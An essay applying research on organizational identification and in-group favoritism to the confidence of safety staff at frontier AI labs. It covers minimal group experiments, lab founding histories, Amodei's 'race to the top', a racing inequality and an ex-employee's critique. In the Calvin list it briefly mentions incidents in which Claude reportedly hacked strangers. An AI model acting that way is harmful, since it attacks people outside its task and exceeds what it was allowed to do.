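# Organizational identification and in-group favoritism toward one's own AI lab

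## How people come to define themselves through an employer

Organizational identification is a feeling of oneness with an organization. People who identify with their employer take its successes and failures as their own. Management scholars have written about it since the 1940s. Interest grew from the late 1980s, when some of them began to draw on social psychology research on in-group favoritism, the tendency to judge or treat one's own group better than other groups beyond what the facts support. Both ideas may help explain the confidence of staff at companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several of these companies compete, and each has staff who believe that theirs is the one that should lead. At most one of these groups can be right, so the facts about the companies cannot explain all of this confidence.

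Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Safety researchers at these companies work on keeping advanced AI systems reliable, overseen and harmless. Some test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Others study what goes on inside a model, train it to be honest, or build monitoring meant to detect dishonesty. Many of these researchers think AI could do enormous damage, yet they work for a company that builds it. Believing that their company is different from the others would make that choice much easier to live with.

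Employees who believe their AI lab is more careful than its rivals may be right, and they may be well placed to see it. The belief may instead come from in-group favoritism, or from hiring and pay, since people tend to join a company they already think well of, and a financial stake gives them a reason to keep thinking well of it. The case for favoritism rests on half a century of research on groups, which began with groups formed on trivial grounds.

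### Favoring a group that means nothing

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate. Muzafer Sherif had already shown, in holiday camps for boys, that a contest only one side can win is enough to turn groups against each other, even when friends are on opposite sides. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments in which Tajfel removed the contest, along with acquaintance, past quarrels and personal gain, leaving only the division into two groups.

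*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure, which began with a trivial task. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or said which paintings they preferred from a set by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". They had assigned the boys at random, but each boy believed that his answers had determined his group. He did not know who else was in it. Working alone, he then divided money between pairs of other participants, never himself, and knew them only by a code number and a group label.

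The boys made these awards by choosing from matrices, which are lists of paired payments. Call the payment to a member of one's own group *x* and the payment to a member of the other group *y*. Four strategies are possible, and *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*, a later experiment that used the same tool, sets them out:

- parity, where *x* equals *y*;
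- maximum joint profit, the largest *x* + *y*;
- maximum in-group profit, the largest *x*;
- maximum difference, the largest *x* − *y*.

Several of these strategies can lead to the same choice in a single matrix. Researchers therefore use a series of matrices, each paired with a reversed version, and calculate from the answers how strongly each strategy influences people's choices.

A textbook from Lumen Learning gives an example of the choice that made the experiments famous. A boy could award 13 points to each recipient, or 8 to the member of his own group and 3 to the other. The second option puts his own side five points ahead, but it gives his side five fewer points than the first option and the two recipients fifteen fewer in total.

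In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and his former student John Turner reviewed a decade of such studies and reported that participants cared more about maximizing the difference between the groups than about maximizing their own group's profit. They also reported that fairness had a real influence on the choices, which popular accounts tend to omit. Participants were less generous when both recipients belonged to the other group than when both belonged to their own, although generosity would have cost their own group nothing. They still favored their own group when the experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random, so the favoritism does not depend on a belief that fellow members are similar to oneself.

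Participants may have been playing along, since an experimenter who mentions two groups may be hinting that the groups should matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in interviews afterwards, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act on it. They added that the objection does not explain why participants didn't take the hint to cooperate and get as much money as possible from the experimenters, which they could equally have done. This is a fair point, but it does not settle how people behave outside experiments that ask them to choose payouts from a matrix.

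Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found the effect in all 20 countries tested, though its size varied. They also summarize a 2017 meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies) by Pechar and Kranton, which found that discrimination grew when participants thought they had chosen their group or shared its fate, and when experimenters primed them with loyalty or competition. It shrank when experimenters stressed equality. People who work at an AI lab have chosen it, and they share its fate in a way that participants grouped by how they estimated dots did not.

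### From a label to a self-image

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain why people would accept less money for their own group so that it got more than a group of strangers. The theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves, that part of their self-image (their social identity) comes from the groups they belong to, and that they judge a group only by comparing it with others on qualities they value. People will therefore want their own group to do better than a relevant rival, and will try to create a difference where they find none. This explains why participants chose 8 for their own group and 3 for the other over 13 for each. Money was the only basis for comparison in the experiment, and equal awards would have left the groups level.

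One of Turner's experiments more closely resembles professionals judging each other's work. He had 144 male undergraduates discuss a topic in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rate their own group's work and another group's. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence was important for them, favored their own group more than science students did. On some measures, the bias was also larger when both groups were arts students or both were science students. Tajfel and Turner admitted that the results were complicated. If they generalize, people should favor their own group most on the quality they care about most, which for a safety researcher is how responsibly the company behaves.

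The theory predicts bias only when members see the group as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison that matters to them, and they regard the other group as comparable. A lab's staff are therefore more likely to compare it with another lab than with a supermarket chain.

Turner and his students developed self-categorization theory from the late 1970s to explain the mental process by which people come to see themselves as group members. In *The social identity perspective*, Hogg, Abrams and colleagues (2004) write that people picture a group as a prototype, a loose set of attributes that makes members look similar to each other and different from outsiders. The prototype usually describes an ideal member and exaggerates the contrast with the other group. When people categorize themselves as members, they begin to see themselves through the prototype and to think and act as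 a member should. Hogg and colleagues call this depersonalization. It happens only while the category is salient, meaning that it comes to mind easily and fits the situation. The same person can identify as an AI researcher at a scientific conference and as an OpenAI employee an hour later, when people start discussing which company cuts corners.

A group's prototype also shifts with the group it is compared to. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) cites an experiment in which psychology students thought of their group as intelligent when they compared themselves with art students, and as creative when they compared themselves with physics students. The staff of an AI lab would probably do something similar, describing their company as careful when they have a faster rival in mind and as technically serious when they are thinking of its academic critics.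 Both descriptions could be true, but staff would still be choosing the one that flatters the company in each comparison.

### Oneness with an employer

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael (1989) brought these ideas into the study of work with *Social identity theory and the organization*. They treated organizational identification as one form of social identification, which they defined as a perception of oneness with a group of persons. They expected it to grow where the group is distinctive and prestigious and where rival groups are prominent, and to lead members to support the institution and to stereotype themselves and others. Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994), in *Organizational Images and Member Identification*, described identification as the degree to which people define themselves by the qualities they believe define the organization. Their example is a salesman whose idea of who he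 was changed after he moved from an obscure firm to 3M. He found that he no longer had to justify his existence to customers, and that he came across as warmer and friendlier.

Researchers mostly measure organizational identification with a short questionnaire that Mael developed. In *Alumni and their alma mater*, Mael and Ashforth (1992) tested their model of identification on 297 graduates of an all-male religious college. Respondents to Mael's questionnaire rate how far they agree that criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult, that its successes are their own, and that they say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about it. They don't rate how good the organization is, so a high score does not in itself indicate a favorable opinion of the employer.

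Identification is easy to confuse with commitment and job satisfaction. According to Ashforth and colleagues, a committed employee has a positive attitude toward the company but remains separate from it, and could come to feel the same way about another company that earned it. An employee who identifies with the company sees that particular company as part of who they are. Job satisfaction is narrower and means liking the work and its conditions. An engineer can enjoy the job, admire the management and still leave for a competitor without regret, while a miserable colleague may lose sleep over a hostile newspaper article about the company. Consistent with this, Ashforth and colleagues cite a study in which identification, unlike commitment, was associated with negative emotions. In practice the measures overlap, and one standard commitment questionnaire includes the statement that the organization's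 problems feel like one's own, which would also fit Mael's scale.

Riketta's 2005 meta-analysis found that organizational identification and organizational commitment are strongly correlated. According to Ashforth and colleagues, it also found that commitment was more closely tied to job satisfaction, and identification to extra-role performance, the work people do beyond what their job requires. Lee, Park and Koo (2015) pooled the literature again in *Identifying Organizational Identification as a Basis for Attitudes and Behaviors*. They found that identification was significantly linked to performance both within and beyond the job, and that it affected behavior even after accounting for people's general attitudes to their work. The effects were stronger in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, so the pooled results may overstate them for the United States, where most frontier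 labs have their headquarters.

People who identify strongly with their employer tend to want to stay and to help out, but are only slightly better at the job itself. ScienceForWork's *How an Employer-Employee Identity Discrepancy May be Exhausting Your People*, a summary of a 2021 evidence review by Wietrak, Barends and Rousseau, reports that identification has a correlation of 0.17 with performance and 0.35 with contextual performance, which includes teamwork and adaptability. For the intention to leave, it gives two estimates, −0.48 and −0.66. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 3 percent for performance, 12 percent for contextual performance, and 23 percent for the intention to leave on the smaller estimate.

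These figures don't show whether such people judge their employer accurately. Ashforth and colleagues list positive evaluations and defense of the organization among the outcomes that researchers have tied to identification. They also list drawbacks. A 1975 study in a research-and-development setting found that people who identified more were less effective and less creative, which Ashforth and colleagues call a curious finding. Other research links identification to sticking with a failing project. Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks suggested in 1998 that people who identify too much may suppress dissent when doubt is called for and become unable to question the organization's ethics. This last point would matter a great deal for safety researchers, but it was only a suggestion about what might happen.

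The direction of causation is also unclear. *Antecedents of Organizational Identification* (Weisman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a review of 394 articles, lists prestige, distinctiveness, a reputation for integrity, and a match between the employee's values and the organization's among the causes of identification. A safety researcher who joined a lab because it seemed the most responsible one would score high on identification for that reason. Identification cannot have produced the researcher's good opinion of the lab, which came first, but it may make that opinion harder to give up.

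In *Back to the Future*, Ashforth and Mael (2024) looked back on their original article after 35 years and described what they would do differently. They would write more about why identification matters than how it occurs, and give more space to feeling and less to thinking. They would rely less on social identity theory and more on other accounts of identity. They would also write less about the organization and more about other things people identify with at work, which often matter even more. In *Foci of attachment in organizations*, Riketta and van Dick (2005) had already found that people are on average more attached to their immediate workgroup than to the organization. This complicates the case of AI labs, because a safety researcher may identify with the safety team, or with a community of researchers across several labs and universities, and feel somewhat cool toward the company.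 People can also identify with one side of an employer and reject another.

### Attachment without hostility

People may favor their own lab without despising the others. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner thought in 1906 that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders have the same source. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that he was wrong. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. But the correlation between how highly the groups thought of themselves and how much distance they kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer also pointed to minimal group experiments in which participants distributed negative outcomes instead of rewards. The bias largely disappeared, as if people were willing to help their own group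 but reluctant to hurt the other.

The experiments with costs are the weaker half of Brewer's case. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Pechar and Kranton's meta-analysis found few studies that confirm the difference between rewards and costs, and others that find no such pattern. The original matrices also pose a problem for Brewer. A boy who prefers 8 points for a member of his own group and 3 for a member of the other, rather than 13 each, may bear the other group no malice, but he has taken ten points from one of its members to put his own group ahead. The East African data are stronger evidence for her main claim, that people can think very well of their own group without any particular feeling against others.

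Favoritism of this kind works mostly through small kindnesses. *With malice toward none* (2014) develops the idea that even a trivial connection to another person tips a judgment in their favor by earning them the benefit of the doubt. This can produce unequal treatment even when no one thinks badly of outsiders, because outsiders do not get the same charity. Good relations between the staff of rival labs are therefore poor evidence against favoritism. Safety researchers at one lab can like and admire their counterparts at another, meet them at conferences and sign open letters with them, and still be biased.

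Brewer described conditions under which attachment to one's own group turns into hostility toward others. One is a sense of moral superiority. When members treat their own rules as the absolute standard, they go from being indifferent to groups with other rules to feeling contempt for them. Another is that members believe the other group threatens their interests or survival. Both conditions could arise among AI labs, which compete for the same customers and argue about who is being reckless.

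### From schoolboys to AI researchers

Working at a frontier lab differs in many ways from being assigned to a group in an experiment with dots on a screen. Some of these differences suggest that the experiments understate the effect, though not all do. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish identification triggered by a situation, which fades as soon as an experiment ends, from a deeper kind that changes how people see themselves. Minimal groups produce the first kind. Years of shared work under pressure, on something everyone involved considers historic, should produce much stronger identification.

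Knowing more about the groups involved may reduce favoritism. Tajfel's participants knew only a number and a group label for the people they were paying. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of several classic experiments in social psychology, argues that this design prevents people from using the considerations they normally rely on, such as merit, need and past dealings, and that social norms restrain open partiality outside the laboratory. Researchers at an AI lab know a lot about their own company, often know something about its competitors, and belong to a profession that values being right. Their knowledge may make them rely less on the group label, but it could also give those who are already biased better arguments for their views. Tajfel's experiments can't show which of these happens because they were designed to exclude such knowledge.

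Lab employees have a financial stake in their employer, whereas participants in minimal group experiments had nothing to gain from favoring their group, so any favoritism had to come from the grouping. Turner even found that participants gave themselves relatively less when sharing with a member of their own group than when sharing with an outsider. At a frontier lab, salary and shares push a person's opinion in the same direction as loyalty, and an outside observer who hears a researcher praise the company cannot separate the two influences.

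Most minimal group research has used white, middle-class university students from rich countries, and Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues rightly warn against generalizing from them to humanity. This is less of a problem than usual when applying the findings to AI researchers, who are also unrepresentative of humanity, and many of whom were such students not long ago. But the two populations still differ in age, expertise and responsibility, and the experiments have lower stakes, since a mistaken award of points harms no one.

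The most important difference is that bias is harder to identify in AI labs than in Tajfel's experiments. Tajfel assigned his groups at random, so overestimators could not on average deserve more than underestimators, and any preference between them was favoritism. Researchers don't join AI labs at random, and the labs have different owners, different rules about when to release a model, and different records of keeping their promises. A researcher who rates one lab above the others may be showing loyalty or may be judging the labs accurately.

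## The view that a more careful lab should be at the frontier

Many safety researchers at frontier labs would say that loyalty has little to do with their view of their employer. Their argument has three steps. First, powerful AI is coming whether or not their company builds it. Second, companies differ in how careful they are, so it matters which of them leads. Third, a careful company can change how the others behave only if it is at or near the front, where it has the most capable models to study and the attention of governments, customers and talented researchers. Anyone who accepts all three steps has a reason to help build a technology they consider dangerous. The argument does not specify which company is the careful one, and the founders of several rival labs have reasoned in much the same way.

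### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version of this view a "race to the top", in which a company leads commercially while acting responsibly, so that its rivals have to match its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of disaster depends on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. A company that chose well could make everyone's models safer, because others could adopt the methods it published and would want to match its reputation.

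Amodei gives recruitment as an example. Many of the people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also admits to a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

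The recruitment story is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in it. A more public example came in September 2026, when he proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and committed Anthropic to doing so. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same within hours. Even the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in a long attack on the company titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But the speed of Altman's promise also suggests that he did not need much persuading, and it matters less which lab leads if the labs are similar.

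### Labs founded out of distrust

Distrust of an existing lab helped start several of today's competing AI companies. The first lab to be distrusted in this way was DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In a May 2015 email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit structure under which the technology would belong to the world and the people working on it would get startup-like pay.

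Musk was more alarmed. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, according to The Decoder. He had already competed with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted Sutskever for an open-source nonprofit to counter Google, while Hassabis was telling Sutskever that Google was the best place for him. OpenAI's original case for being trusted therefore rested mainly on who would own the technology.

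*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. The founders offered a safety-first culture, and Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. They also made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter.

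Musk's quarrel with OpenAI was about its structure. He left its board in 2018 after offering to lead the organization and being turned down. A year later OpenAI adopted a "capped profit" model and took a billion dollars from Microsoft, which Musk has complained about since. Fortune (2023) reported that when he launched xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand "the true nature of the universe". He also argued that this goal would make its AI safe, because a system that was as curious as possible would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. OpenAI's founders gave a different account of the dispute in a 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2024). They wrote that Musk had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, told them they would fail, started a competitor and then sued them. They also published an email in which he had urged them to raise billions of dollars a year.

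Sutskever co-wrote that post. He left OpenAI two months later, and in June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said they would make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure and the distraction of product cycles. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but when he left he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI safely. It is reasonable to guess that distrust of OpenAI motivated him, but he did not give that as his reason.

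In each case the founders promised to avoid what they thought was wrong with the older lab, whether that was private ownership, careless leadership or pressure to sell products. Each new lab also added a competitor to a race that most of the founders thought was dangerous. OpenAI's history is a particular problem for the argument. Its founders set it up as a check on Google, and within six years some of its senior staff had left to start a lab as a check on OpenAI. Founders may sincerely intend to be more careful, but they can't guarantee that their company will stay careful under commercial pressure.

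### What happens when a group splits

Social psychologists' studies of such breakups in other settings suggest how leaving affects the people who leave. For *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the PDS and RC, the two organizations formed when the Italian Communist Party split in 1991. The interviewees disagreed about what the old party had been, but each presented their own faction as true to its real identity and the other faction as a departure from it.

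Sani and Reicher argue that people who share a group identity expect to agree, at least eventually. They can tolerate disagreement over policy as long as they see it as being about how to express that shared identity. A schism becomes possible when one side thinks the other's position contradicts the group's identity.

In *Contested identities and schisms in groups* (2000), Sani and Reicher applied this to the Church of England by analyzing a video and a booklet that opponents of women's ordination had produced for a rally. The opponents said that ordaining women would change the essence of the Church, cutting it off from other Christians and altering its doctrine. Whether they meant to leave or to stay and fight depended on whether they expected to be heard. Sani and Reicher therefore associate schism with the perceptions that the group's essence has changed and that one no longer has a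 voice in it.

A later survey, *Should we stay or should we go?* (2002), tested a longer chain of causes on 211 Church officials who opposed the ordination of women. In its model, members who see a new norm as changing something central to the group come to believe that others have subverted its identity. They then feel unable to voice dissent and stop seeing the group as a single unit, both of which make them want to leave. The answers fitted the model, but other causal orders might fit them too, and the survey measured intentions to leave rather than departures.

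*A theoretical framework for polarization*, a review of research on how divided societies fragment, suggests that the people who lead a split are likely to identify strongly with the group they are leaving and to mind more than others do when it changes. *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement* proposes that disagreement over the best means of achieving shared goals can be enough to cause a split.

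Anthropic's founding fits this research fairly well. Its founders shared OpenAI's aim of building advanced AI for everyone's benefit and thought OpenAI's leaders were betraying it. The part about voice fits less well, since Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and could presumably make himself heard. Anthropic's founders also left as a group, which is consistent with *From fault line to group fission* (Hart and Van Vugt, 2006), whose three experiments on small groups supported the idea that groups split along existing subgroup lines after a conflict. Musk also alleges betrayal in his complaint about the abandoned nonprofit, and he had asked for control but did not get it. OpenAI's founding was ordinary rivalry, because most of its founders had never belonged to DeepMind.

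A company that begins with a split has to explain why its founders left, and the explanation will include a comparison with the company they left. New employees hear it when they apply and repeat it when friends ask why they work there. At Anthropic, "more careful than OpenAI" may therefore be part of what the company means to its staff, as well as a judgment they have reached. If so, evidence that OpenAI had improved would be unwelcome, because it would weaken Anthropic's reason to exist. This is an extrapolation from churches and political parties to AI labs. It also doesn't settle who was right. Both halves of the Italian party were sure that the other half had betrayed it, so that kind of certainty is poor evidence. But Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI for years and may have judged it correctly.

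### Amodei's answer to a critic

Outsiders can check a lab's claim to be more careful by looking at what it gives up for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei replied on X in October 2026, listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer.

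Three of the decisions concerned the models. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The second decision was to adopt biological safeguards so strict that, he says, biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against the company. The third was to write long reports on the risks of its models.

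Four more were political: Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its support for chip export controls, its dispute with the US Department of War over military use of its models, and an essay on AI policy. The other two were about money. The company refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and it gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Calvin had made a list of nine items too, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces:

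- an in-house team designing chips;
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power;
- Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks;
- heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research;
- a revised safety policy without the earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop;
- a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of models;
- a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers;
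- a comment that "you can't do safety from second place";
- the draft bill, which would have overridden much of state law.

Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. The remark about second place, one of those three, also conflicts with what he wrote a month later, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

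Sacrifices are better evidence than statements, because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose easier ways to do it. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions involved sacrifices and does not think any of them was a scheme, although he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Some probably also helped Anthropic commercially. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors as well, and Amodei himself says that a reputation for safety helps with hiring.

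Amodei's claim that his list far outweighs Calvin's is hard to assess because the lists measure different things. Amodei's is mostly about how much Anthropic will sacrifice to be careful, while the first half of Calvin's is about how hard Anthropic is pushing the technology forward, and a company can do a great deal of both. Neither list covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, so the exchange can't show that Anthropic is more careful than they are. That would require assessing every lab in the same way, which some outside organizations attempt with safety grades.

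### Joining with doubts

People can accept the argument without thinking very highly of the lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, much of it working on risks from advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published before he started the new job, he judged the company "net positive in expectation", meaning that he expected it to do more good than harm.

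Carlsmith argued that frontier labs can do some useful things better than others can. They can test safety methods on the most capable models and share the results, demonstrate alarming behavior, tell governments what is going on, and support regulation with some credibility. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but noted that this thought experiment can mislead, since one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

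The same post is harshly critical of Carlsmith's new employer. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic or its competitors continue. The only good justification he could see for developing superintelligence now was that someone else might do it anyway. One reader commented that Carlsmith had fully justified not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. Another replied that he had weighed the arguments differently.

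The second reader seems right, since Carlsmith's conclusion requires only that Anthropic be better than the likely alternative, and may not require even that. He wrote that whether the company does more good than harm was not decisive for him, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. So the fact that a safety researcher works at a lab is weak evidence that they want it to win.

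Carlsmith also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. In the discussion on another copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, on what would make him stop if he ran an AI company. Karnofsky said he would want no further part in it if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, and in particular on whether other companies or governments would respond to it.

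### When racing pays

It is possible to write the case for racing as an inequality. Suppose that either a careful lab or its rival will lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a disaster. Call the chance of disaster p_own if the careful lab leads and p_rival if the other one does. By racing, the careful lab raises its own chance of leading by q. Racing also makes everyone hurry, which adds a to the risk whoever wins. The careful lab replaces its rival in a fraction q of cases, and in each of these the risk falls by the difference between the two labs. Racing therefore lowers the total risk only if

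q(p_rival − p_own) > a

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. If q is 0.10, p_rival is 0.20, p_own is 0.10 and a is 0.008, the left side is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010. That is more than 0.008, so the lab should race, though the gain is only 0.2 percentage points. If the gap between the labs is halved to 0.05 with everything else unchanged, the left side falls to 0.005, which is less than 0.008, and racing makes disaster more likely. The lab breaks even at a gap of a/q, or 0.08.

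Amodei could object that the inequality describes a strategy he disowns, in which a careful lab tries to get there first. In CA23's view, Anthropic is nonetheless following that strategy by racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 also predicts that the lead will be less than a month, which would leave little time for extra care and bring p_own closer to p_rival.

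The race to the top adds a second benefit, because a lab at the front may also make its rivals safer. Suppose that after racing there is still a 0.60 chance that the rival leads, and that the careful lab's example lowers p_rival by s. This adds 0.60 × s to the left side. With the smaller gap of 0.05, racing would be worthwhile if s exceeded 0.005, or half a percentage point. A modest influence on competitors could justify racing even for a lab only slightly more careful than them. But s should include only the influence that a lab gains by racing, and Amodei accepts that a lab would have some influence without being in the lead.

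All of this assumes that somebody will build the technology. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that one could build it more safely than competitors. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei would answer that he has called for a slower pace and for legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race, and objects to leaving the industry to police itself.

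The inequality is very sensitive to how a lab's staff rate themselves against their rivals. If they estimate the gap at 0.10 when it is 0.05, they will support a race that increases the risk, believing that the race reduces it. Staff at the rival lab may make the same calculation in their own lab's favor. If both labs then race equally hard, neither improves its chance of leading, so q is zero for each. If the risk each lab adds can be summed, the chance of disaster rises by 0.016.

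## The view that insiders' confidence is in-group favoritism

A lab's staff may overestimate the gap between themselves and their rivals because they need the gap to be large. Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) is the fullest statement of this view by someone who has worked at a frontier lab. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

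### From trust in one lab to distrust of the others

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted the people building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as humans in every area) to understand its risks and make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead is an altruistic act, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. He grew disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

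Anthropic's staying ahead does good only if the other labs would do worse in the lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. Judging them more charitably would make it harder for Anthropic to defend its own speed on safety grounds.

Zarkesh thinks the same incentive affects individual employees. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. If OpenAI turns out to be about as careful as Anthropic, someone who has spent two years helping Anthropic beat OpenAI may have made the world more dangerous for nothing. He found this possibility harder to dismiss as he saw competitors adopt many of Anthropic's concerns. He also writes that biases are hard to recognize among intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues who share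 them, and that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left.

This goes further than the favoritism in Tajfel's experiments. Attachment without hostility, of the kind Brewer described, isn't enough to justify racing. Anthropic could be excellent and still have no reason to race if OpenAI were excellent too. If Zarkesh is right, a survey should find that employees who joined to do good have a lower opinion of rival labs than colleagues who joined for the salary, because only the first group needs to believe the rivals are worse.

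He uses the same reasoning to explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. In his account, it now regards progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable, and it has dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. These changes fit his explanation, but a company that judged its rivals accurately might have made them too as the technology advanced and competition grew.

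Zarkesh praises Anthropic's safety research, its work on regulation, the precedents it set for transparency and its efforts to make AI's risks known. He also lists the company's recent sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He weighs these against the pressure Anthropic put on OpenAI and Google, the help Chinese developers got from training on its models' outputs, and a hostility to competitors and to China that he believes has held back cooperation. He doesn't try to measure either side, so his conclusion that the net effect is hard to defend is a personal judgment.

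### What Anthropic's staff have in common

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. According to the article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), people inside the company believe that AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious, and they treat these beliefs as obvious and righteous. Amodei promotes his views in essays, long internal memos and talks to all staff twice a month, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests".

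None of these three beliefs ranks one lab above another. The Post also found a more relevant belief at the core of the culture, that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. A former employee who left in 2026 described the attitude as "We're going to put on our capes", and said staff thought that acquiring more power was responsible because the company would use it responsibly. This is close to the first step of Zarkesh's argument, although the speaker was anonymous and had also left. Agreement among colleagues is weak evidence of bias in any case. Anthropic screened recruits with a "culture interview", so many probably held these views before they arrived.

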